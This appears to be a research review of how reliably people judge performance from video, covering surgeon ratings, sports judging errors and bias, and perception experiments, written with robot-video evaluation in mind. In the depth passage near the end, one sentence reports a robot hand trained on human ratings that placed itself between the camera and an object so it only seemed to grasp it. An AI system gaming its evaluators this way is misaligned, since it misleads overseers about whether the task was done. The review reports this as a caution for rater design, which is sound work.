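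The variance of the logarithm of an odds ratio is at least 4/n, where n is the number of patients who had the outcome. An ordinary confidence interval of 0.65 to 0.68 implies a standard error of about 0.0115 on the log scale. That would require at least 4/0.0115², or about 30,000, cases of bleeding, but the seven studies together covered fewer than 18,000 operations.

The same method can also miss real links. When two studies disagree, it multiplies the standard error by 12.7 instead of the usual 1.96, and with three studies it multiplies it by 4.3. So the lack of a significant link with deaths, leaks and readmissions is weak evidence that there is none. Birkmeyer and colleagues did find significant differences in deaths and readmissions.

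### Newer studies of surgeons and single operations

*Surgeon Skill and Perioperative Outcomes in Robot-Assisted Partial Nephrectomy* (Wang, Wilder and colleagues, 2024), a more recent study from Michigan, found broadly similar results to the first. At least three peers rated each clip of surgeons removing kidney tumors, and the study compared the ratings ten surgeons received with their patients' results. For each extra point on the five-point scale, the rate of cancer at the edge of the removed tissue was 8.2 percentage points lower, and the readmission rate was 5.7 points lower.

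Those estimates are probably much less certain than they look. The interval for the first is 7.2 to 9.2 points. If the ten surgeons were the data points, an interval that narrow would require a correlation of about 0.99 between ratings and results, so the analysis probably counted each patient as separate evidence about the link. Highly rated surgeons also did worse on one measure. They more often cut off the kidney's blood supply for over 30 minutes, perhaps because they were sent harder cases.

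Evidence that ratings predict the outcome of the specific operation in the video is more mixed. In Zwart and colleagues' study of bile duct surgery, leaks followed 8 of the 64 operations with low scores (12.5%) and 10 of the 195 with higher scores (5.1%). However, they chose the cutoff between low and high scores because it gave the biggest effect. An ordinary chi-square test on these counts gives a P value of about 0.04, and allowing for that choice would raise it. Seven of every eight low-scoring operations did not lead to a leak, so a low score is a reason for concern but does not mean that a leak is likely.

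Favazza, Rubinov and colleagues (2026), in *Manual Video-Based Skill Assessment Does Not Predict Postoperative Outcomes*, found no link between video ratings and patient outcomes in 164 complex robotic operations on the upper digestive tract, liver and pancreas. At least two trained experts scored each video with GEARS, a rating scale for robotic surgical skill. Each extra point was associated with 1.2 times the odds of a complication, but the interval ran from 0.8 to 1.8, so the odds could be somewhat lower or higher with better scores.

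This study is weaker evidence against video ratings than the title suggests. On a scale from 5 to 25, the scores had a standard deviation of only 0.86, which left little variation for predicting outcomes. The analysis also adjusted for operating time. If less skilled surgeons take longer and long operations cause complications, that adjustment removes part of the effect of skill.

*Outcome prediction in bariatric surgery through video-based assessment* was also limited by a narrow range of scores. This 2023 study covered 162 sleeve gastrectomies by seven surgeons, and at least 30 trained lay raters scored each video. Only nine patients had serious complications, too few to show a link with the ratings. Unlike in Scally and colleagues' study, higher scores were associated with more weight loss, but only after adjustment for patients' characteristics. Only 55 patients still had data at 12 months.

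The most direct test is an experiment by Ballo and colleagues, summarized in DuCoin (2025), *Bariatric Surgeons Are Unable to Predict Complications Based on Surgical Video*. Ballo's team showed specialist surgeons videos of 25 sleeve gastrectomies, 13 of which had led to a complication, and asked them to predict whether each one had. The specialists were right 47.3% of the time, about as often as a coin toss. They expected more complications where the operating surgeon had lower skill ratings, but this did not help them predict complications in these 25 cases.

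Some of this failure may have little to do with video. Surgeons are poor at predicting the results even of operations they have just performed. *Systematic review and narrative synthesis of surgeons' perception of postoperative outcomes* covers two studies, with 274 patients between them, in which surgeons estimated the risk of a leak after joining two ends of bowel. They expected about half as many leaks as occurred, and their predictions were no better than chance. In one of the studies, when a patient who had a leak was randomly paired with one who didn't, the surgeons had given the first patient the higher risk only about 40% of the time, compared with 84% for an online calculator. A leak can depend on the patient's health and healing as well as on what the surgeon did or saw.

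### How often ratings would put two surgeons in the right order

The Illinois results allow a rough estimate of how useful ratings are for comparing two surgeons. The correlation between ratings and complication rates was −0.54. If both follow a bell curve, then for two surgeons picked at random

share of pairs in the right order = 1/2 + arcsin(0.54)/π = 0.68

In other words, the higher-rated of two surgeons would have the lower complication rate 68% of the time when ratings are averaged over at least 12 raters. With a single rater about as reliable as those in Gates and colleagues' study, this would fall to 61–63%.

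Complication rates are partly luck, so not all of the misses would be the raters' mistakes. But two surgeons picked at random often differ a good deal in skill, and for two similar surgeons the share would be closer to 50%. None of these studies tested whether one rater can correctly order two similar performances, which is what robotics teams often ask of an annotator. Their best evidence is that the average of many raters' scores can separate the best surgeons from the worst.

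### Skill, or something that goes with it

Even where ratings predict outcomes, skill may not explain the outcomes. The highest-rated surgeons in the 2016 sleeve gastrectomy study performed an average of 240 weight-loss operations a year, and the lowest-rated performed 105. Busy surgeons get more practice, but they may also have more experienced teams and hospitals better prepared for complications. Technique also differed in the 2019 study, where 83.3% of the highest-rated surgeons reinforced the line of staples in the stomach and none of the lowest-rated did. That might explain some of the difference in bleeding.

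In the pooled results, Woods and colleagues found that video ratings were most strongly linked to medical complications, such as pneumonia and kidney failure, which should depend less on a surgeon's hands than bleeding does. Good care on the ward could explain this link, although a clumsy or slow operation can also lead to medical complications. In the Illinois study, by contrast, ratings correlated more strongly with complications that the team had classed in advance as related to skill (−0.51) than with the rest (−0.20), but with 17 surgeons the difference could be chance.

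Dlouhy, Rao and colleagues (2014), in *Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery*, pointed out that surgeons perform gastric bypass in a fairly standard way, and that the link the original study found between video ratings and complications might not hold for operations with more varied techniques.

A hospital that only wants to choose a surgeon can use video ratings even if skill isn't why highly rated surgeons' patients do better. The cause matters more when people train performers to earn higher ratings. If patients do better because their surgeons work with experienced teams, teaching a surgeon to move more smoothly on video will not reduce complications.

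## What competition records show about the errors of sports judges

Most surgeons in the rating studies scored only a few videos each, too few to show how any one of them tends to err. International sports judges mark hundreds or thousands of performances, and colleagues always mark the same ones. Their records show how large a typical error is and whether a judge favors particular athletes.

### How a gymnastics panel works

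In gymnastics, one panel of judges scores a routine's difficulty and another scores its execution. Each execution judge starts from 10 points and subtracts set amounts for faults such as bent legs or a fall, following a rulebook called the Code of Points. Officials then drop the most extreme marks and average the rest. At the 2023 World Championships, each apparatus had seven execution judges and only the middle three marks counted, according to *Judging the judges*, an Olympics.com interview with the researcher Hugues Mercier.

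These judges mostly watch routines live, once and at full speed, with screens between their tables to discourage them from conferring. Officials use recordings afterwards to review routines on which the marks differed widely or to work out more carefully what a routine deserved. The records are therefore mainly evidence about live judging. Someone comparing robot videos can often replay them, which should help, but rarely has such a detailed rulebook or a judge's training.

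### From a mark to a marking score

*Judging the Judges* (Mercier and Heiniger, 2018) describes the statistics behind the Judge Evaluation Program, which the international gymnastics federation uses to give judges feedback, choose judges for major competitions and detect bias. The data came from 21 competitions held from 2013 to 2016. They include 78,696 marks for 11,940 performances in artistic gymnastics, the discipline that includes vault, bars and floor exercise. The watchmaker Longines, which helped develop the program, paid for part of the work.

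A judge's error is the judge's mark minus the control score, which is the best available estimate of what the performance deserved. The federation's technical committees work out some control scores from video after a competition, but they had not done so for every routine, so Mercier and Heiniger used the median of all the marks they had for each routine. If seven judges give a routine 8.6, 8.7, 8.8, 8.8, 8.9, 9.0 and 9.2, the control score is 8.8, and the judge who gave 9.2 has an error of +0.4.

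Next, they grouped routines by control score and calculated the standard deviation of the errors in each group. This spread of judging error shrinks as routines get better, and an exponential curve fits it closely:

spread = α + β·e^(γ × control score)

They estimated α, β and γ from the marks. Heiniger and Mercier (2018), in *National Bias of International Gymnastics Judges during the 2013–2016 Olympic Cycle*, give these values for men's artistic gymnastics:

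| Control score | Spread of judging error |
|---|---|
| 7.0 | 0.31 |
| 7.5 | 0.27 |
| 8.0 | 0.24 |
| 8.5 | 0.20 |
| 9.0 | 0.15 |
| 9.5 | 0.09 |

An excellent routine has few faults, so judges have little to miss or interpret differently. A mediocre routine has many.

The marking score takes this into account by dividing a judge's error by the spread expected for a routine of that quality:

marking score = (mark − control score) / expected spread

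An error of 0.3 is ordinary for a routine worth 7.0, where it gives a marking score of 0.97, but very large for a routine worth 9.5, where it gives 3.3. To get a judge's overall marking score, the program squares the scores for all the judge's marks, averages them and takes the square root. A perfect judge would score 0, and a typical judge scores about 1.

The program also flags a mark when its error is more than twice what is normal for that judge. For a routine worth 9.0, a judge with an overall marking score of 0.7 can be off by 0.21 points before the program flags the mark, while a judge with a score of 1.5 can be off by 0.45. Accurate judges therefore have less room to cheat unnoticed. About 5% of marks exceed the limit. Mercier and Heiniger stress that a flagged mark may be an honest mistake, or even correct when the rest of the panel is wrong.

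### Mediocre routines are the hardest to put in order

We can use these spreads to estimate how often one judge would rank two routines in the wrong order. Robotics teams ask annotators to make a similar comparison. Suppose one routine deserves 7.0 and another 7.5, and the judge's errors are independent and follow a bell curve. The judge's two marks will differ by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of √(0.31² + 0.27²) = 0.41. The true gap is 1.22 times this standard deviation, so the judge would give the worse routine the higher mark about 11% of the time. For routines worth 8.5 and 9.0, the same calculation gives about 2%.

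| Routines compared | Chance that one judge reverses their order |
|---|---|
| 7.0 and 7.5 | 11% |
| 7.5 and 8.0 | 8% |
| 8.0 and 8.5 | 5% |
| 8.5 and 9.0 | 2% |
| 9.0 and 9.5 | 0.2% |

The routines in each pair are half a point apart, but the judge is far more likely to rank the mediocre ones in the wrong order. If robot annotators err in a similar way, they will have the most trouble comparing two attempts that are both full of small mistakes. Averaging marks from more raters would help. Five judges with independent errors would then reverse the 7.0 and 7.5 routines only 0.3% of the time.

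Judges can be more precise at the top of a competition and still struggle to rank the gymnasts there, who are often much less than half a point apart. If two routines deserve 9.0 and 9.1 and the spread of judges' marks is 0.15 for both, a single judge would put them in the wrong order about 32% of the time.

Mercier and Heiniger found that judges make smaller errors on vault than on most other apparatus, but ranking vaults is no easier because many gymnasts perform the same ones about equally well. *Is the Quality of Judging in Women Artistic Gymnastics Equivalent*, a study of the 2011 European Championship, found high reliability in most events, with ICCs of at least 0.95 for the panel's average. Reliability was lower in some vault and floor finals. Similar performances lower the ICC even when judges' errors are no larger, but a few judges' marks in those finals also correlated poorly with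 their colleagues'.

### What the federation learned about its judges

Pommel horse is much harder to judge than vault. In the Olympics.com interview, Mercier says that an error of 0.3 or 0.4 is "completely normal" for a pommel horse routine worth 7.5, but that marking a 9.1 vault as 9.5 would be outrageous. Judges move between apparatus, so the difference probably comes from the task rather than the judges. The program fits a separate error curve for each apparatus to make judges' scores comparable. A robotics team comparing its annotators would need a similar correction if some of them watch harder tasks.

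Female judges were about 15% more accurate than male judges in artistic gymnastics. Women judge almost only women's events and men almost only men's, so differences in training and routines could explain some of the gap. Male judges have to learn six apparatus instead of four, and men's routines contain more elements. But there was also a gap, though a smaller one, in trampoline, where male and female judges train together for the same task. Mercier and Heiniger suspect this is partly because far more women than men do gymnastics, which leaves more good female candidates to choose from.

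The federation also learned that the judges it chose itself were no better than the others. In artistic gymnastics, officials drew the regular panel's five judges at random from the national federations' nominees. The international federation chose two more, called reference judges. If these two roughly agreed with each other but their average was far from the panel's score, the final score was halfway between the two scores, which gave the reference judges as much influence as the whole panel.

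Mercier and Heiniger compared the marking scores of reference judges and regular panel judges and found no significant difference in artistic gymnastics. In the other disciplines, reference judges were either indistinguishable from regular judges or worse. The comparison could understate the reference judges' accuracy, because the five panel judges influence the median more than the two reference judges do. If the reference judges correctly saw a fault that most of the panel missed, they would look less accurate. Still, Mercier and Heiniger found nothing in the records to justify the reference judges' extra power, and they advised the federation to remove it. The 2023 World Championships used seven judges with equal power, which is consistent with that advice.

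An earlier version of the program had also given judges a ranking score for putting the best gymnasts in the right order. To test this idea, Mercier and Heiniger took the eight finalists in the men's floor exercise at the 2016 Olympics and simulated marks from 1,000 judges of average accuracy. They then tried three ranking scores:

- The simplest counted how many swaps would correct a judge's order. It treated swapping two gymnasts who were 0.1 points apart as equal to swapping two who were a full point apart.
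- Another gave less weight to swaps between close competitors. Its results were more similar to the marking score, so it added little.
- The last also gave more weight to the top places. It punished good judges for one unlucky slip near the top and rewarded erratic judges who happened to get the medalists right.

The federation stopped using ranking scores partly because a judge who ranks everyone correctly but is always too strict is still not applying the rules. That objection matters less for robot comparisons, where only the order counts. The problem with close pairs still applies, because a team that rates annotators by their share of correct choices counts a mistake on a near tie as heavily as one on an obvious difference.

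### Other sports, and the exception of dressage

In a companion paper with the same main title, *Judging the Judges*, Heiniger and Mercier (2018) applied the method to more than 700,000 marks from eight sports. They again took the panel's median as the control score. In every sport except dressage, judges agreed more closely as performances approached perfection.

In diving, trampoline and snowboarding, judges also agreed closely about very bad performances. They have little to disagree about when a diver lands flat or a snowboarder falls early. They disagreed most about performances in the middle of the scale. Gymnastics has few scores near zero, so its records mostly show only the decline in error toward the top of the scale.

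Aerials, a ski event with separate marks for air, form and landing, had both patterns. Skiers often fall on landing, so landing marks cover the whole scale, and judges disagreed most about landings with marks near the middle. Air and form rarely get very low marks, and their pattern was closer to the one in gymnastics. Robot attempts range from complete failures to clean successes, so, as with landings, judges may disagree most about attempts that partly succeed or succeed clumsily.

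In dressage, where a rider guides a horse through set movements, judges agreed most about average performances and less about better ones. According to Heiniger and Mercier, the simplest explanation is that judges disagree about what makes a performance better than average. The rules may leave too much to judges' taste, or judges may apply them inconsistently. Other analysts found the same pattern for individual movements such as pirouettes.

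This exception may matter for robots because annotators who choose the better attempt overall have no agreed list of deductions, and two skilled attempts may differ mainly in style. Annotators could then disagree more as policies improve, even if each sees the motion accurately.

### National bias

The best-documented systematic error in judged sports is national bias, in which judges favor athletes from their own country. It can be hard to separate from leniency, because a judge who is generous to everyone will also be generous to compatriots. Braeunig (2025), in *National bias in international sports judging*, found 12 studies that used regression models to separate the two. The bias appeared in figure skating, ski jumping, diving, dressage and several kinds of gymnastics. Across studies with comparable figures, it ranged from 13% to 50% of the standard deviation of judges' scores for the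 same performance.

For gymnastics, Heiniger and Mercier modeled each mark as

mark = control score + (judge's usual leniency + national bonus) × spread + random error

The model also allowed for lower marks for a compatriot's close rivals. The table gives the national bonus as a multiple of the normal spread of judging error:

| Discipline | All gymnasts | Top eight finalists |
|---|---|---|
| Men's artistic | 0.43 | 0.68 |
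| Women's artistic | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Rhythmic | 0.34 | 0.30 (not significant) |
| Aerobic | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Acrobatic | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Trampoline | −0.05 (not significant) | 0.02 (not significant) |

In men's artistic gymnastics, the bonus for compatriots was nearly half the normal spread overall and about two-thirds of it for finalists. The finalists' bonus was only 0.06 to 0.15 points, depending on the apparatus, but their scores are often that close. If a judge with this average bias marked two equally good finalists, one of them a compatriot, the compatriot would get the higher mark about 68% of the time instead of 50%.

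Some judges gave compatriots a bonus of two to three times the normal spread. Those figures may be too high, because the most extreme results in a large group are usually partly due to chance, especially for judges who marked few compatriots. National averages can also mislead. In men's artistic gymnastics, the average bonus was 0.71 for South Korean judges and −0.12 for Dutch judges, but both countries had good and bad judges.

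To see whether the bias affected results, Heiniger and Mercier recalculated the rankings without marks from judges of the gymnast's own nationality. Finals on a single apparatus almost never had such marks. The marks are harder to avoid in all-around finals, where gymnasts compete on every apparatus, and removing them changed the ranking in 42% of those finals. Only one podium changed. Removing any judge's marks can reorder a close field, so bias may not explain all of these changes.

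The 2018 analysis found no significant bias by judges against their compatriots' closest rivals. According to Braeunig, the published version, *Judging the judges* (Heiniger and Mercier, 2021), did find some in women's artistic and rhythmic gymnastics, but it was only 5–7% of the standard deviation of scores.

People who judge recordings of robots can't favor a compatriot, as a sports judge can, but some may have a stake in the result. A developer who recognizes their own lab's policy might favor it, which is a good reason to hide policy names, as Atreya and colleagues did.

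### When other judges offset a bias or add to it

The effect of a biased judge also depends on the rest of the panel. *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making* (Zitzewitz, 2006) found that judges favored compatriots in both ski jumping and figure skating, but that the other judges reacted differently in the two sports. *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right* (Zitzewitz, 2014) explains that the other four ski jumping judges each lowered their scores slightly, which canceled the advantage. In figure skating, the other judges raised their scores.

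Zitzewitz (2012), in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, found that skating judges placed compatriots 0.45 standard deviations higher than other judges did. The compatriot judge accounted for only 25–30% of the total boost to a skater's average score. The rest came from the other judges, which Zitzewitz takes as evidence that judges trade votes for each other's skaters. Skaters also scored higher when they had compatriots on the panels of other events, as vote trading would predict.

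Incentives may explain part of the contrast between ski jumping and figure skating. Ski jumping's international federation chose the judges for major events and tended to pick the least biased, while in figure skating, national federations chose them and tended to pick the most biased.

After a vote-trading scandal at the 2002 Olympics, the International Skating Union stopped disclosing which judge gave which score. It hoped that judges would secretly break corrupt deals, but secrecy also made it harder for outsiders to detect bias. The advantage of having a compatriot on the panel rose by about 20%, though the increase was not statistically significant, so there is no sign that secrecy helped. The union later made judges' scores public again. Dumoulin and Mercier recount in *Accuracy and National Bias of Figure Skating Judges* that it also suspended two Chinese judges whom it suspected of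 favoring Chinese skaters at the 2018 Olympics.

In *Nationalistic bias among international experts*, Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski found that ski jumping judges still favored compatriots in the seasons from 2010/11 to 2016/17, but that the other judges did not significantly correct for it. Science Norway reports that judges from one country gave compatriots an extra 0.22 points, while the standard deviation of judges' scores for the same jump was only 0.3.

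The newest data come from freeski halfpipe, in which skiers perform tricks on a U-shaped course. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, analyzed 29,383 scores from 2012/13 to 2023/24. Until 2018, a skier's result was the average of all five judges' scores. From the 2018/19 season, panels usually had six judges, and officials dropped the highest and lowest scores. The bonus that judges gave skiers from their own country fell from 0.365 points on a 100-point scale to 0.125, which was no longer significantly different from zero.

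The researchers conclude that dropping extreme scores made individual judges less biased. This is plausible, because the official results mark dropped scores and judges may not want theirs dropped often. But the 95% confidence interval for the 0.240-point fall in bias runs from a fall of about 0.57 to a rise of 0.09, so the result could be due to chance. Officials also introduced an automatic alert for large gaps between judges' scores soon afterwards. Dropping extreme scores probably helped, but these data do not establish that it did.

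### Errors that the whole panel shares

Vote trading seriously limits the use of the panel's median as the control score. If a compatriot judge persuades most of the panel to add 0.2 points, the median rises too, and an honest judge who refuses appears too strict. Zitzewitz avoided this problem by comparing the same skaters' scores with and without a compatriot on the panel. Their scores for the judged parts of the performance were higher with a compatriot, but their formula-based difficulty scores and deductions for obvious faults such as falls were not significantly different. They probably had not simply skated better.

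Honest errors can go undetected in the same way. A whole panel might misread an ambiguous rule or miss a fault that none of the judges could see from their seats. The error figures also would not show the effects of viewing order or an athlete's reputation if these moved every judge's mark equally.

When judges' errors are independent, the median score is a good substitute for the true quality. With seven judges, measuring errors from the median would understate their spread by only about 4%.

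Errors that all judges share can make a reversal much more likely in the earlier example. Suppose the shared error has a standard deviation of 0.2 points and is unrelated from one routine to the next. One judge would then reverse the 7.0 and 7.5 routines 16% of the time instead of 11%, and the average of five judges would reverse them 7% of the time instead of 0.3%. The judges' measured errors would not change, because a shared error moves every mark and the median by the same amount.

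Control scores from video can reveal some of these errors, but people produce those scores too. Mercier and Heiniger report that the federation's reviewing committees had two to seven members, who sometimes averaged their scores and sometimes agreed on a single score through discussion. Some reviewers might be friends of the judges or know the original marks.

Wang and colleagues used the majority vote as the right answer. This has the same weakness, since an annotator who was right when the other two were wrong would count as mistaken.

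## Experiments on what viewers can and cannot see in recorded movement

Competition records can't reveal a fault that every judge missed, but in an experiment researchers can know the right answer in advance. For example, they can film someone lifting a box of known weight and ask viewers how heavy the box was.

### What movement alone reveals

In the 1970s, the psychologist Gunnar Johansson attached small lights to actors' joints and filmed them so that only about a dozen moving dots were visible. Viewers still had a vivid impression of a person walking, dancing or cycling. They needed only about 200 milliseconds to recognize walking but recognized nothing in a single still frame, according to *Four-Day-Old Human Neonates Look Longer at Non-Biological Motions of a Single Point-of-Light*.

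Viewers can also judge some forces from recorded movement. In *Visual perception of lifted weight*, Runeson and Frykholm (1981) filmed a person lifting and carrying a box, with only 21 bright patches on the person and the box visible. The estimates of 26 observers rose by an average of 0.87 kg for each extra kilogram in the box, with a standard deviation of 3.8 kg. When observers watched live lifts in full view, their estimates rose by 1 kg per kilogram, with a standard deviation of 3.1 kg.

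If the errors follow a bell curve and are independent between lifts, an observer would correctly pick the heavier of two boxes that differ in weight by 5 kg about 79% of the time from the patches and 87% from the live view. This is good evidence that movement reveals weight, but 5 kg is a very large difference for a robot that handles cups.

Before every five judgments, Runeson and Frykholm showed the observers a sample lift and told them the weight lifted. Bingham (1987), in *Kinematic Form and Scaling*, found that people can judge weight without such a reference but do so more accurately with one.

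People may not know which cues they use. *Visual perception of lifted weight* (2025), a blog post named after the original paper, reports that observers in pilot tests with ordinary views mostly credited facial expressions, straining muscles and sounds for their judgments. The patches removed all of those cues, but observers could still judge the weight.

Viewers can partly tell when a person is only pretending that a box is heavy. *Using kinematics to perceive expectations and deception* (2025) describes a 1983 experiment in which Runeson and Frykholm had actors lift a 4 kg box as if it weighed 6.5, 11.5 or 19 kg. Viewers, who again saw only bright patches, detected the pretense more often when the actor imitated a greater weight. They overestimated the real weight, but by roughly the same amount whichever weight the actor imitated.

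Runeson and Frykholm's explanation is that people who lift a heavy box have to lean to keep their balance, and can't easily fake the lean with a light one. A robot arm bolted to a table doesn't have to lean. In one of Bingham's experiments, which comes closer to that case, lifters curled a weight with one arm while keeping their backs against a wall and an elbow on a block. The way the weight's speed changed during the curl gave viewers only limited information about how heavy it was.

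*Perception of kinematic characteristics in the motion of lifted weight* found that the speed of the lift influenced viewers more than the other two cues tested, one of which was the angle of the hips. A robot's speed depends on its policy and motors, and a strong arm can lift a full cup as fast as an empty one, so viewers would then lose one of their best cues to the cup's weight.

### Faults that viewers miss

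*Judging the judges' performance in rhythmic gymnastics* tracked the eyes of ten international, ten national and ten novice judges as they watched videos of a five-gymnast team. The international judges reported only about 40% of the true errors, and the other two groups reported about 20%, according to *Gaze Behavior of Referees in Sport* (2020), a review of 12 eye-tracking studies by Ziv, Lidor and colleagues.

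The international judges looked at the errors they missed for about as long as the errors they reported, so where they looked doesn't explain which errors they missed. The same judges would probably catch more faults by a single performer, because following five gymnasts at once is hard. But in another study that Ziv and colleagues review, four nationally certified judges made about 12 mistakes on videos of individual balance beam routines, compared with an expert who had watched in slow motion.

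Missed faults can lead a rater to prefer the worse of two recordings. Suppose one robot attempt contains two faults and another contains four, all equally serious. A rater has a 40% chance of noticing each fault, chooses the attempt with fewer noticed faults, and guesses if the numbers are equal. That rater would choose the worse attempt about 27% of the time. If the chance of noticing each fault were only 20%, this would rise to about 36%.

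In the Olympics.com interview, Mercier argues that a large panel still approximates the true quality well because different judges miss different faults. That is a good reason to trust the panel's ranking, but a large panel doesn't correct marks that are all too generous.

Raters also look at some parts of a performance much more than others. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Wolframm, Reuter and colleagues, 2024) tracked the eyes of 20 dressage judges and found that they looked mostly at the front of the horse. Similarly, someone who looks mostly at a robot's gripper might not notice its elbow brushing a shelf.

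### Playback speed

Slow motion can help viewers catch some of what they would otherwise miss. *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* (Spitz, Moors and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier experiments in which slower speeds helped soccer officials judge offside more accurately and recognize fouls in crowded scenes.

Slow motion can also make an action look more deliberate. *Slow Motion Increased Perceived Intent* (Converse, Caruso and Burns, 2016) reports four experiments with 1,610 people, using surveillance footage of a murder and broadcasts of violent contact in American football. Viewers saw more intent in slow motion, partly because they felt the person had more time to act. According to Chicago Booth's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict*, this happened even when they knew how much time had really passed.

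Spitz and colleagues report that the odds of a unanimous first-degree murder verdict were four times higher among juries that saw only the slow-motion version. *Slow motion increases perceived intent* (2016), which summarizes four further experiments with 2,737 people, reports that showing both speeds reduced the bias but did not remove it. Medical Xpress (2016) reports that viewers who saw both speeds were still just under twice as likely to vote for first-degree murder. The researchers had no independent record of what the gunman or the football players intended, so the experiments show that speed changes verdicts but cannot show which speed leads to the right one.

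Spitz and colleagues tested 88 elite soccer referees on 60 tackles from international matches. Each referee saw half the clips in real time and half at quarter speed, and chose no card, a yellow card or a red card. Their choices matched an expert panel's 61% of the time in real time and 63% of the time in slow motion, which is not a significant difference.

But slow motion made the referees harsher, which the accuracy figures did not show. It multiplied the odds of a more severe decision by about 2.5. Under the team's statistical model, an average referee judging a typical yellow-card tackle has a 6% chance of giving a red card in real time and a 13% chance in slow motion.

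*Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?* (Mather and Breivik, 2020) found no such consistent bias. The study showed 80 elite English officials 60 incidents, playing two clips of each before asking for a decision. The officials called the contact deliberate in 53.8% of judgments after slow motion and 56.3% after real time, not a significant difference. Slow motion sharpened the distinction between yellow-card and red-card incidents by making the former look less severe and the latter more severe.

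The two referee studies may disagree because they cut their clips differently. Spitz and colleagues showed the same action at both speeds, so the slow clips lasted longer. Mather and Breivik's clips all lasted six seconds, so the slow ones left out more of the build-up. Soccer's rule-making body recommends slow motion for facts such as the point of contact and normal speed for the intensity of an offense, which seems sensible given both sets of results.

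People who compare robot videos rarely need to judge intent, but they do judge smoothness and hesitation, which depend on timing. A half-second pause lasts two seconds when the video plays at quarter speed. At four times normal speed, it lasts an eighth of a second, or about four frames at 30 frames per second, and a viewer could easily miss it.

### Camera position

Viewers often have to work out a three-dimensional posture from a flat image. In *Judging the cross on rings* (2005), Plessner and Schallies tested this with the cross, a position on the still rings in which the gymnast's arms should be horizontal. They photographed gymnasts from several positions at once, then asked 40 gymnastics judges and 40 laypeople how many degrees the arms in the photographs were from horizontal. The judges did much better than the laypeople, but their error rate still rose as the view moved away from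 the front.

A judge has to correct for the camera's position, and the size of the correction follows from simple geometry. If the camera is at shoulder height and some distance away, arms held 10 degrees off horizontal will look 10 degrees off when filmed from the front, 14 degrees off if the camera moves 45 degrees to the side, and 19 degrees off at 60 degrees.

Changing the camera view doesn't affect every judgment. Half the officials in Mather and Breivik's study saw wide views and half saw closer views from another camera. The view made no significant difference to how heavy or deliberate they thought the contact was, or to the punishment they chose.

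Camera position can matter more when it hides the performer's body. *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent than dash camera footage* (Turner, Caruso and colleagues, 2019) compared videos from body-worn and dashboard cameras in eight experiments. Viewers of real police incidents rated officers' actions as less intentional in body camera footage than in dashboard footage (5.10 against 5.61 on average).

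To find out why, the team filmed people deliberately doing things such as tipping over a cup:

| View | Average rating of intent |
|---|---|
| Body camera, wearer's body hidden | 4.97 |
| Body camera, wearer's arms or feet visible | 6.46 |
| Dashboard camera | 6.40 |

Because these actions were deliberate, we can tell that viewers who couldn't see the wearer's body judged them less accurately. In a follow-up, adding the wearer's name and photograph made little difference. The camera angle also affected legal judgments. After reading a police report, 70.6% of people who watched the dashboard video of the incident would have indicted the officer for assault, compared with 48.6% of those who watched the body-camera video.

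A camera on a robot's wrist is a little like a police body camera, since it moves with the robot and may show little of its arm. Viewers might judge its videos differently from videos taken from across the table, though they may not attribute intent to a robot as readily as to a police officer.

Surgeons have also described what a single camera misses. In *Video-based assessment (VBA) of an open, simulated orthopedic surgical procedure* (Al-Hubaishi, Hillier and colleagues, 2023), five surgeons rated overhead videos of four residents repairing broken forearms on cadavers. The ICC was 0.832 for the average of the five ratings, or about 0.50 for one surgeon. Because there were only four residents, the confidence interval for the average is very wide, from 0.247 to 0.988.

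In interviews, the surgeons said that residents sometimes moved out of view, and that they couldn't see the residents' body language or how they worked with an assistant. Poor sound was a bigger problem. But the surgeons liked being able to rewind when their attention lapsed.

### What a recording leaves out

Contact force is probably the most important thing missing from recordings of robots. Suppose a gripper holds a 300-gram cup between two fingers and the coefficient of friction is 0.5. Each finger must press with about 3 newtons to keep the cup from slipping. If the cup is rigid, a grip of 5 newtons and a grip of 30 newtons will look the same, even if 31 newtons would break it. Viewers can see a slip, a dent or a crack, but much of the range of force between slipping and damage has no visible effect.

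Studies of people's ratings offer little reassurance on this point. The officials in Mather and Breivik's study rated contact as heavier in incidents that the referee on the field had punished more severely, but no one had measured the force. In Zwart and colleagues' study of bile duct surgery, two trained graders' scores for gentleness with tissue hardly correlated.

Depth is also hard to judge from a single camera. If a cup 8 centimeters wide and 1 meter from the camera appears 80 pixels wide, moving it 2 centimeters sideways shifts it by 20 pixels in the image, but moving it 2 centimeters directly away shrinks its width by less than 2 pixels. A gripper that stops just short of the cup can therefore seem to have reached it. In one case, a robot hand trained on human ratings learned to position itself between the camera and an object so that it only seemed to grasp the object.

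People can misjudge three-dimensional shape even when they see with both eyes. Todd and Norman asked observers to judge the shape of real and virtual objects from texture, motion and the difference between the two eyes' views. The observers made large errors in a consistent direction and differed widely from one another.

A camera also can't record what is behind an object. If a robot's finger scrapes the far side of a cup, viewers can't tell unless the cup moves or the robot visibly changes course. In a crowded scene, the robot's arm may block the view at the moment of contact.

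Some events are too brief to appear in a video. A camera that records 25 frames per second takes a picture every 40 milliseconds, and a hand moving at half a meter per second travels 2 centimeters in that time. A tap that lasts 10 milliseconds can begin and end between two pictures. Playing the video more slowly doesn't reveal the missing tap, which only a faster camera or another sensor could have recorded.

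Even when the camera captures the right moment, viewers can misjudge where something was. Ziv and colleagues describe an experiment in which ten assistant referees watched 40 simulated offside situations and judged the attacker's position when a teammate passed the ball. When the attacker was exactly level with the offside line, the international referees were wrong 42% of the time and the national referees 72%. One possible cause is the flash-lag effect, in which a moving object appears further ahead than it is at the moment of another brief event. Someone deciding whether a gripper opened before a cup touched the plate has a similar problem, although pausing the video should help.

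### How well viewers can judge each feature

In the table below, "measured" means that researchers compared viewers' judgments with a known answer. None of the experiments above tested how accurately people judge robots, so every entry about robots is an inference.

| Feature | How well viewers can judge it from video | Measured or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | Probably well if the final result is in clear view, but one camera can make a failed grasp look successful | Inferred |
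| Smoothness | Probably well at normal speed when the difference is large | Inferred |
| Hesitation | Probably well at normal speed, but short pauses are easy to miss in a sped-up video | Inferred |
| Force: weight lifted by a person | Fairly well, with a standard deviation of 3.8 kg from bright patches alone | Measured |
| Force: a robot's grip | Poorly, unless the object slips, bends or breaks | Inferred |
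| Near misses | Probably poorly, especially when the gap is in line with the camera or a lot is happening at once | Inferred |
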